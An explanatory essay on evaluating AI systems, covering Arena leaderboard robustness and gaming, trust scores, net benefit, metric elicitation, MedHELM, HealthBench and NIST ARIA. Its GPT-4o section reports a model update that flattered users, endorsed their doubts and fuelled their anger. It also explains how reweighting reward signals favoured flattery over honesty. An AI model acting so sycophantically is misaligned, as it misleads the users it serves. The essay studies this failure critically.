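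A company can train its next model on Arena's questions and votes. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the real leaderboard, but it suggests that a model can learn to please Arena's users without becoming much better in general.

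According to The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps companies suit their models to millions of people's preferences. Whether this is positive depends on what people prefer. Users gain if a company finds the version that gives the clearest answers, but the votes would look the same if it found the version that flatters them most.

Arena, then called LMArena, changed its leaderboard policy a month after the audit (LMArena, 2025). If a company has tested more than ten versions at once, Arena now marks the released model's rating as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised a public list of retired models, after the audit found that 205 of the 243 had been dropped from the comparisons without notice. It did not adopt the audit's main recommendations, to limit private versions to about three per company and to publish every rating.

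### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In one set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. In both of those votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Without these losses, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 and took first place.

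These were the two most influential votes in the set, and removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The top two models were practically tied, so the result shows that their order meant little, not that the whole ranking was arbitrary. A ranking of teams in the American professional basketball league had the same weakness, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

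The MT-bench ranking, based on experts' judgements of answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the use of experts and the design of the questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, which would tend to leave larger gaps between their scores than on a leaderboard with dozens.

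Someone who wanted to cheat would add votes rather than remove them. Huang and colleagues cite research finding that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Arena's defences include a daily limit on votes from each network address and software that detects automated visitors.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, even though users had liked it in tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

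OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways:

- tests on fixed sets of questions, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model
- safety tests, mostly about harm that a malicious user might do
- an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and use of it with those of other users

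The model generally did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers had misgivings about it. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert (2025) estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that such a review produces hundreds of signals, and observes that researchers and engineers tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

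OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company reduced the problem by changing the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### How approval became a training signal

After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

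OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal counts for 80%, users for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
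| Each counts for 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Training would favour honesty under the first set of weights and flattery under the second, even though the answers and people's opinions of them would be the same in both cases.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. It has not said how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert thinks people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. If few people do, the signal reflects the tastes of a minority.

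The A/B test doesn't prove that people prefer flattery either, because the update changed several things at once and users may have liked one of the others. To isolate the effect of flattery, researchers would have to give people the same advice with and without flattery, and record how they rated it, how much they trusted it and whether they followed it. Ratings alone would not be enough, because the experiment with psychology students suggested that people may follow a chatbot even after noticing its mistakes.

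Ratings may also depend on who gives them. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer. Unlike a stranger reading the same exchange, someone who describes a quarrel with a friend has a stake in being told they were right. ChatGPT's button ratings and Arena's votes usually come from the person who asked the question. However, a stranger would be a worse judge of whether the answer met that person's needs.

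### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability, invented facts and an unsuitable personality, could now stop a release, as safety problems already could. They could do so even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

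These were promises, and OpenAI is the only source for most of the story. The case also can't show how much weight testers' doubts deserve in general. Testers may have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, and a company would need to record their opinions before every release to find out. (Evaluators can also use expert testers in more structured ways.)

OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but less with bad advice whose effects they never trace back to the chatbot.

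### Vote-based rankings in late 2026

A high preference score is good evidence that voters like a model's answers when they first read them. This is useful for tasks such as writing a speech or planning a holiday, where the quality of an answer depends largely on the user's opinion. When the answer concerns medicine or law, the score is at best evidence of perceived trustworthiness, because most voters can't check the answer.

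Even as a measure of preference, the ranking is weak evidence of which model is currently best. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model, so voters would prefer it to that model in about 51% of comparisons. The tenth model was 26 points behind the leader, and voters would still prefer it to the leader in about 46% of comparisons. In September, the margins of error for the top two models had been four and five points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site. With ratings this close, the 11 points that Arena considers a minimal effect of private testing would lift the tenth model to joint third.

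Arena's ranking also differs from rankings based on ability. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index, was eighth on Arena's list, one point behind the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Arena has meanwhile become a large business. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but it sells analysis to the companies whose models it ranks. This is a good reason for outsiders to keep auditing the rankings, though it doesn't show that they are biased.

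The company has also begun to measure some of what ordinary votes miss. In October, it added a ranking for alignment, which covers whether a model does things nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary version. None was among the top ten on the text leaderboard in November.

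## Can stakeholders' priorities be built into a score?

A buyer who sees one Arena ranking for users' preferences and another for alignment still has to decide how much each matters. Some researchers have tried to make that decision in advance with a single score for trustworthiness. Others ask stakeholders about their priorities and calculate a score from the answers.

### Scores for trustworthiness itself

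Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, proposed NetTrustScore, which combines a model's correctness with its confidence. They assume that people trust someone less for being confident when wrong or hesitant when right. If C is the model's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, a right answer scores C^α and a wrong answer scores (1 − C)^β. The exponents α and β adjust the reward and the penalty, and the researchers set both to 1. NetTrustScore is the average of these scores over all the questions.

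They tested four image recognition networks on 2,500 pictures. The scores ranged from 0.713 to 0.776 and ranked the networks in the same order as accuracy did. The highest-scoring network also had the highest average confidence when it was wrong, at 57%, compared with 49% to 52% for the others.

The formula also rewards overstated confidence. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives its confidence as 80% every time. Its score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it gave its confidence as 100% every time, its score would rise to 0.80, although users could no longer tell that it is sometimes wrong. The score therefore fails Van Calster and colleagues' requirement that correct probabilities should get the best expected score. The researchers suggest raising β for medical uses, to penalize overconfidence more. But a wrong answer given with 100% confidence already scores 0, the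 minimum, so raising β to 2 would leave the overconfident model's score at 0.80 and lower the score of the model reporting 80% to 0.648.

Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models. Reliability, Competence, and Confidence in Decision-Making*, argue for using AUC instead. They call a model trustworthy for a set of tasks if no other model could serve its users better, however those users weigh the different kinds of error, provided they choose the best threshold for their purpose. They prove that a model meets this definition if it ranks cases in order of their true probabilities, even if the probabilities it gives are wrong. Such a model also has the highest possible AUC.

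They tried this on survey data by predicting which American households own their homes. Selecting by accuracy, NetTrustScore and AUC gave three different models. When each model used its own best threshold, the one selected by AUC was right 74.4% of the time and the one selected by accuracy 73.9%. The advantage was small, given a margin of error of about 0.4 points on each figure.

The proof concerns a perfect ranking, but real models rank cases imperfectly. An imperfect model with a higher AUC than another may still do worse at the threshold a particular user needs. Users also have to find that threshold. If a model predicts a 2% risk for patients whose actual risk is 10%, a doctor who wants to act at a 10% risk has to know to set the threshold at 2%. Philosophers often describe trust as a relation with three parts, in which one party trusts another to do something. Vashistha and Farahi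 leave out the party who trusts, in order to simplify the problem, so their score can't differ between a patient and a hospital. They call their work a first step.

Test suites for language models, such as TrustLLM, measure several qualities, and anyone who combines the results into one score has to decide how much each quality counts. Suppose model P scores 90 for truthfulness and 70 for safety, while model Q scores 76 and 88. With equal weights, Q scores higher overall, by 82 to 80. If truthfulness counts for 60%, P scores higher, by 82 to 80.8. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement about priorities, and a user who cares mainly about truthfulness would not share it.

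### The lease study

Another option is to refuse to let one quality make up for another. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, did this for a system that answers renters' questions about tenancy law in New South Wales, Australia. They judged each response in three respects:

- legal correctness, meaning that it addresses the right issue under the right law
- evidence integrity, meaning that its sources exist, apply to the case and support what it says
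- decision safety, meaning that the system was right to answer, ask for more information, decline or refer the renter to someone else

A response can fail in just one of these respects. It might reach the right conclusion from another state's law, or give a plausible answer when a fact that decides the case is missing. The researchers also listed seven kinds of serious failure, such as an invented citation or an unsupported deadline. A response counts as trustworthy only if it meets every requirement for the question and contains none of these failures.

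They wrote 2,000 questions and kept 300 for the final test. Five versions of the system, all built on the same small language model, answered those 300, and two legal experts assessed the answers. Each version in the table adds a safeguard to the one above it.

| Version | Correct answers | Trustworthy responses | Serious failures | Right decision whether to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly from retrieved sources | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 68.3% |
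| Checks that the sources apply | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% | 68.7% |
| Builds the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 69.0% |
| Checks statements against the evidence | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 69.0% |
| Chooses whether to answer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 88.7% |

From the first version to the last, accuracy rose by less than two points, which could be chance, while serious failures fell by almost three quarters. The third and fourth versions had the same accuracy, but the fourth gave 18 more trustworthy responses out of 300. Someone choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to add the extra check.

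Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the safeguards target the same faults that the measure counts. It is unclear why the fourth version gave trustworthy responses to 78.0% of questions but made the right decision about whether to answer only 69.0% of the time, since a trustworthy response is supposed to require the right decision. Perhaps the experts accepted some decisions that differed from the expected one. Liang and colleagues tested structured questions, which they consider simpler than many renters' real stories, and did not study what renters did with the answers.

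The study uses no weights, but choosing which failures count as serious still sets priorities. A renter who can't get a lawyer might prefer an answer that is probably correct but weakly cited to a polite refusal. Researchers would have to ask renters about such preferences to reflect them.

### Net benefit

For a classifier that answers yes or no, it can be enough to ask the user how high the risk would have to be before they would act. A doctor who would follow up a patient with a 10% risk of illness, but not one with a lower risk, has a threshold of 10%.

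The doctor's threshold shows how they weigh the two kinds of error, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains. Suppose that treating an ill person does good G, and treating a healthy person does harm H. At a risk of p, treatment is worthwhile if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the threshold, so H/G = p/(1 − p). At the doctor's 10% threshold, this ratio is 1/9, so the doctor considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless follow-up. A patient can also set the threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

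Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract false alarms from correct detections:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p),

where N is the number of people tested. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the profit of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate before subtracting the cost from the income, and p/(1 − p) is the exchange rate between false alarms and detections.

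The table applies the formula to the screening models A and B from the earlier example. It also shows the result of following up all 1,000 people without a model. Following up nobody always scores 0.

| Risk at which the user would act | False alarms as bad as one missed case | Model A | Model B | Follow up everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.091 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
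| 10% | 9 | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0 |
| 21.4% | 3.7 | 0.049 | 0.049 | −0.145 |
| 33.3% | 2 | 0.040 | 0.015 | −0.350 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.033 | −0.010 | −0.500 |

At a threshold of 10%, B's 0.073 is as good as finding 73 ill people per 1,000 with no false alarms, and A's 0.056 is as good as finding 56. At 33.3%, A is better. They tie at about 21%, where one missed case counts for about 3.7 false alarms, because moving from A to B adds about 3.7 false alarms for each extra case found. A user therefore only needs to know whether their threshold is above or below about 21%.

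The table also shows when neither model is worth using. Someone who would act at a 1% risk would do better to follow up everyone, because 1.3% of the people B clears are ill. Someone who would act only at a 40% risk would do better to follow up nobody than to use B, because only 37.5% of the people it flags are ill.

When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, accuracy got worse but net benefit did not. They recommend that every evaluation of a medical prediction model report a measure like net benefit.

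A threshold depends on facts as well as values. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents one in ten heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only above a 10% risk of a heart attack. If the drug prevented two in ten, the threshold would be 5%. Two doctors with the same values may therefore have different thresholds because they disagree about how well the treatment works, which a good trial could settle.

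Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises them to choose the range beforehand, in discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups, because one threshold is unlikely to suit everyone. If a model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, people can agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold. Using ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to every woman or to none, at every threshold in the doctors' range of 5% to 40%. The same range includes the threshold at which models A and B tie, so the doctors could not agree on a model in this way.

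Decision curves are hard to read, even for specialists. Vickers and colleagues report that a respected epidemiologist said he had found at most a couple of people in the world who could explain them. They have also seen speakers show a decision curve and then admit they did not understand it. A hospital could avoid the problem by leaving out the curve and stating how many false alarms count as much as one missed case.

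### Finding the weights by binary search

Metric elicitation infers a threshold from people's choices between models, because many people would struggle to name one. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to do this with few questions. In each question, a person says which of two confusion matrices they prefer. A confusion matrix is a table that counts a model's true and false positives and negatives.

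The number of ill people in the data is fixed, so the true positives and true negatives determine the other two counts. In the simplest version of the method, the person values a model at

a × TN/N + (1 − a) × TP/N,

where a is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. Every healthy person is either a true negative or a false positive, so this formula ranks models in the same order as net benefit with a threshold of a. The two methods look for the same number.

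To produce confusion matrices that a real model could achieve, the researchers take one model that gives probabilities and vary its threshold. At a threshold of 0 it flags everyone, and near 1 it flags hardly anyone. If the probabilities are correct, a person with weight a will like the results best when the threshold is also a, and will like them less and less as it moves away in either direction. Because there is only one peak, a binary search can find it:

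1. Start with the range from 0 to 1, and take the thresholds at its two ends, its middle and its quarter points.
2. Have the person compare the results of each threshold with those of the next.
3. Keep the half of the range around the threshold whose results they liked best.
4. Repeat with the smaller range until it is narrow enough.

For example, a doctor whose weight is 0.2 compares the counts that different thresholds produce, without seeing the thresholds themselves. In the first round, she prefers the results at 0.25 to those at 0.5, so the search continues between 0 and 0.5. In the second round, she prefers the results at 0.25 to those at 0.125 or 0.375, so the range narrows to between 0.125 and 0.375. After five rounds, the range is about 0.03 wide.

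With four comparisons a round, this takes 20 questions. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, points out that three a round are enough, which reduces the total to 15. Each further round halves the range, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. Every pair also involves a trade-off between the two kinds of error, unlike the pairs in the job-matching study.

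The method assumes that the person cares only about the four counts and exchanges one kind of error for the other at a constant rate, though a longer version handles metrics such as F1, where the rate varies. It also assumes that the model's probabilities are nearly correct and that people make mistakes only when they value the two options almost equally. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the error in the estimated weight stays within a limit. In simulations, where a computer answered according to a known metric, the procedure recovered simple weights almost exactly.

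### Ten people choose a cancer test

Hiranandani's thesis and Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, report the first test with real people. Ten participants imagined that their doctor would use a computer system to diagnose cancer, and chose between pairs of systems. The researchers constructed the systems by training a model on half of 699 breast tumour records and using its results on the other half. A flow chart and a bar chart showed what would happen to 100 patients under each system.

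After the search, participants answered 15 more questions about randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that these were a test. The table shows the estimated weights and how often they predicted the participants' answers. The last column shows the result of applying each weight to the screening models.

| Participants | Weight a | False alarms as bad as one missed cancer | Test answers predicted | Better screening model |
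|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 31 | 87% and 100% | B |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7 | 87% to 93% | B |
| 3 | 0.141 | 6 | 87% to 100% | B |
| 1 | 0.328 | 2 | 73% | A |
| 1 | 0.359 | 1.8 | 87% | A |

Ali and colleagues consider these predictions encouraging, but note that they had no other method to compare them with. The test was also fairly easy to pass. The researchers drew the random pairs from a small circle around the middle of the possible results. If the points were spread evenly, one system would be better on both counts in about half of the pairs, and any sensible weight would predict those answers. Weights of 0.031 and 0.141 would give different predictions for fewer than one question in 15 on average. The test therefore shows that participants cared more about missed cancers than false alarms, but gives little evidence of whether they considered a missed cancer as bad as six false alarms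 or 31.

In interviews afterwards, every participant said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two systems. This supports metric elicitation over asking for a number directly, although people may find it easy to give answers even when they have no settled opinion.

Participants took longer over pairs with similar results, which fits the assumption that they make mistakes mainly when the results are close. The assumption that they trade missed cancers against false positives at a constant rate is more doubtful. One participant tried to minimise missed cancers, but "not when very large number of false positives were there". This participant could have been applying a constant rate, or could have minded each additional false positive more as the total grew.

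The choices were also hypothetical. All ten participants were between 25 and 28 years old, and only two reported some knowledge of healthcare. Several wanted to know what expense, distress and drug side effects a false alarm would cause a patient. Without this information, participants had to guess, so the differences between their weights may partly reflect different guesses. People can also be stricter in a survey than in practice, as Kay and colleagues found with rain forecasts. A clinic could check the weights by describing the follow-up in detail, repeating the questions some weeks later and comparing the weights with what patients choose when they face the decision.

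### Values outside the error counts

Even a perfectly estimated weight covers only the trade-off between two kinds of error. Hiranandani and colleagues explicitly leave out a model's complexity and interpretability. In principle, researchers could add such qualities to the choices. The citizens' juries faced a similar choice, between accuracy and explanation, and researchers could use their votes to estimate roughly how many points of accuracy jurors would give up for an explanation.

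Weighting works only for qualities that differ between the options and that people are willing to trade. The rejected job applicants who wanted to argue with a decision were asking for a procedure, which an employer can provide or refuse whichever model it uses. For someone who fears that a question about pregnancy could get them reported to the authorities, an extra point of accuracy might not matter until the company could guarantee privacy. Minimum requirements, such as avoiding the serious failures in the lease study, suit these concerns better than weights.

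Even the same kind of error can be more harmful in one case than in another. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a patient with school-age children, who may accept a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer than an older patient who dislikes medical procedures. A score that gives every missed cancer the same weight treats the error as equally bad for both patients.

### When groups disagree

Metric elicitation finds the weight implied by one person's answers, but a hospital usually has to choose one model for many people. For fairness metrics, Hiranandani suggests that "groups of ethicists or other relevant decision makers" could answer the questions. But a group has a single weight only if its members already agree or have a rule for combining their answers.

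The result of averaging stakeholders' priorities depends on what is averaged. For example, two doctors at the extremes of the ADNEX range, one who would act at a 5% risk and one who would act at 40%, might have to choose together between models A and B.

| What they average | Result | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Their thresholds, 5% and 40% | 22.5%, just above the tie at 21.4% | A |
| The false alarms each considers as bad as a missed case, 19 and 1.5 | 10.25, well above the tie at 3.7 | B |
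| The net benefit each calculates | 0.046 for A, 0.036 for B | A |

All three averages use the same two doctors' preferences. Averaging net benefit assumes that finding an ill person is worth the same to both doctors, while averaging the numbers of false alarms assumes that a false alarm is equally bad for both. The doctors' choices between models can't show which assumption is right, because they reveal only how each doctor weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, not how strongly the doctor feels about either.

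A majority vote avoids this problem. If each person has one favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, majority votes will consistently favour the middle person's threshold. For the ten participants in the cancer study, that would be about 13%, and B would beat A by eight votes to two. But the result would be the same even if the two who preferred A felt far more strongly than the other eight. And when people disagree about several things, such as missed cases, false alarms and equal treatment of two groups, a majority may prefer one model to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

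Both averages and votes depend on who takes part. Patients bear the harm of a missed cancer, the clinic pays for the follow-ups, and healthy people put up with the false alarms. A panel of doctors might leave out two of these three concerns. If every person gets one vote, a large group can also outvote a small one that has much more to lose, such as the defendants whom a risk score wrongly flags. Neither net benefit nor metric elicitation can determine how much influence each group should have, so whoever commissions the evaluation has to decide that and defend the decision.

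Sometimes nobody has to combine the preferences. If A and B are one model with two thresholds, the clinic can give each patient their own estimated risk, and the patient and doctor can decide whether it is high enough to act on. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated and the decision mainly affects the patient. It would not work in a dispute such as the one over COMPAS, where judges and defendants have different interests in the same decision. The clinic also needs enough staff. If it can follow up only 100 people in every 1,000, it can't offer everyone the 5% threshold, even if every patient would choose it.

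## How can measurements and stakeholders' accounts be combined?

Net benefit and metric elicitation start from an existing list of errors, such as missed cases and false alarms. Interviews, observation and expert review can show that the list is incomplete. Smith argues in *Letting Go of the Numbers* that evaluators need such methods because they can seldom tell from a score what users find wrong with a system or how to fix it. Combining these methods with metrics takes planning, since an interview and an accuracy figure may concern different qualities, users or product versions.

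### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from social science to AI systems that generate text or images. The framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "safe". The systematized concept is an explicit definition, including what to count and how to combine the counts. Measurement instruments are the tools and procedures used for counting, and the measurements are the results.

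A hospital might test a language model that drafts discharge notes, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and what to do next.

| Level | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| Background concept | A "good" note. Family doctors want to see changes to medicines, patients want to know what to do at home, and ward doctors want a draft that needs little editing |
| Systematized concept | A safe note, which has no errors in the medicines, lists every outstanding test and appointment, and makes clear when the patient should seek help |
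| Instruments | A pharmacist checks the medicines against the records, a ward doctor checks the tests and appointments, and a former patient reads the note and says when they would seek help |
| Measurements | Of 200 drafts, 184 pass the first check, 170 the second and 150 the third, and 124 pass all three |

If a safe note has to pass all three checks, 62% of the drafts are safe. If the hospital averaged the three pass rates instead, the result would be 84%. Choosing between these methods is part of defining "safe", and a family doctor can help make that choice without knowing anything about machine learning. The definition also leaves things out, such as editing time. A draft could pass all three checks and still take a ward doctor ten minutes to edit.

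Wallach and colleagues want stakeholders to help write the definition and later check the results, because the instruments are hard for non-specialists to follow. They observe that machine learning researchers often go straight from the concept to the instrument without writing a definition. If the hospital's developers scored each draft by its similarity to a doctor's note, they would in effect be defining a good note as the kind doctors already write. Patients who find those notes baffling would have no written definition to object to.

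For example, one measure of text that demeans social groups counts patterns such as comparing people to animals. People with disabilities might point out that it doesn't count calling them "inspirational", which an outsider could easily mistake for praise.

Wallach and colleagues also describe seven kinds of validity. The hospital could examine them by asking:

- face validity: do the definition and the checks look reasonable to nurses, patients and others?
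- content validity: does the definition cover what matters, and do the checks follow it?
- convergent validity: do the results agree with an established measure of the same thing, such as an independent pharmacy audit?
- discriminant validity: do they differ from measures of other things, such as the length of the note?
- hypothesis validity: do they confirm what people already know, for instance that errors are more common when a patient takes many medicines?
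- predictive validity: do they predict related events, such as phone calls from pharmacists with queries?
- consequential validity: what happens because of the measurement? (Developers might neglect the parts of the note that nobody checks.)

The hospital would have to ask these questions again before using the tool for a new group, such as patients who need an interpreter.

Wallach and colleagues support their framework with arguments and examples, but they do not report an experiment comparing evaluations that use it with evaluations that don't. They also concede that better measurements will not necessarily lead to better decisions.

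### Tasks and scoring guides from clinicians

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a set of medical tests for language models based on a list of what people in healthcare do. The researchers drafted 98 tasks in five categories and showed them to 29 clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians made 107 comments, and the list grew to 121 tasks. The researchers then assembled 37 benchmarks, 13 of them new, to cover every part of the list.

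When asked to match groups of tasks to the five categories, the clinicians chose the intended category 96.7% of the time. This shows that the categories are clear, but people can sort tasks correctly into categories they would not have chosen themselves. The clinicians also rated how comprehensive the list was, and their average rating of 4.21 out of 5 is better evidence on that point. However, the list includes billing, scheduling and messages to patients, and a billing clerk or a patient might have noticed gaps that the clinicians missed.

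The broader list affected the results. The nine models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on communication with patients but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration, which medical exam questions do not test. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th percentile in general rankings but came sixth of the nine in MedHELM. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and 15 of the 22 groups of tasks have only one benchmark each, so the method is now more useful than the particular scores.

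For tasks with no single right answer, MedHELM uses three language models as a jury to rate each response for accuracy, completeness and clarity. It compared the jury with 20 clinicians on 56 responses. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. A difference of 0.04 on 56 responses is weak evidence for MedHELM's claim that the jury beat agreement between clinicians. A simple automatic comparison with a reference answer reached 0.44. The clinicians' low agreement seems the more important result, since it limits what any jury could achieve by imitating them.

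The MedHELM researchers suggest that criteria written for each case might work better. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, takes this approach. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and that a grader marks it as met or not met.

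The hospital could write a similar guide for the note of a patient who is going home with a new blood thinner:

- 10 points for stating the drug and its dose
- 6 points for saying which signs of bleeding need urgent help
- 4 points for giving the date of the next blood test
- minus 8 points for listing a medicine that the hospital has stopped

A draft gets 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 of 20 possible points, or 40%, if it gives the dose and the signs of bleeding but leaves out the blood test and lists the stopped medicine. Physicians can use points to specify what matters for this patient, which they can't do with a general formula. But *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set their weights without a transparent rationale. The guide gives no reason for deducting 8 points for the stopped medicine rather than 20, and a pharmacist might want any draft that lists it to fail.

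*MedHELM* also criticizes HealthBench's scoring guides for rewarding exhaustive, cautious answers. A note that warned of every possible complication could earn many points while burying the one warning the patient needs. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a newer version called HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. It consists of 525 cases based on clinicians' professional questions.

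### NIST's ARIA programme

Scoring guides assess what a model writes, but people may use it in ways that the guides' writers did not foresee. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, therefore combines three kinds of test in a programme called ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a user's dietary needs, or plan trips. The three tests were:

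- model testing, which uses a fixed set of questions
- red teaming, in which people try to make the application break its rules
- field testing, in which people use it for an ordinary purpose of their own

Annotators assessed the conversations from all three tests, and participants in red teaming and field testing filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

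| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, users | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task, but the figures for a single application show how much the kinds of evidence can differ. The overall scores match the result of averaging annotators and users within each test, then keeping the worst of the three tests. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from the fixed questions. These were only eight questions, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for a holiday, with complications such as a nut allergy and coeliac disease. People who planned their own meals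 saw much less risk. Most of them may have had easier requests, in which case the fixed questions revealed a danger that satisfied users could not have noticed.

The television guide shows how a summary score can mislead. Its users' risk score was 5.00, against 3.58 for the annotators, which makes the users seem more worried. That 5.00 is the median of five scores: 0, the lowest possible risk, for revealing spoilers, 1.67 for inaccuracy, and 5.00, the middle of the scale, for each of being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. Their mean is 3.33, which would put users slightly below the annotators and reduce the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55. The users' main complaint was apparently that the guide gave too little information, which a developer could learn only from the separate answers.

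Each task in the pilot also stands in for a more serious risk. For example, keeping quiet about a plot twist represents protecting private or dangerous information. An application might do the first and fail at the second, so the task's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the risk it represents, needs its own test. NIST intends to explore weighting indicators differently. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later versions will let agencies adapt the scores to their own risk tolerance, and ARIA is not a certification scheme.

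### What NIST and the European Union ask of developers

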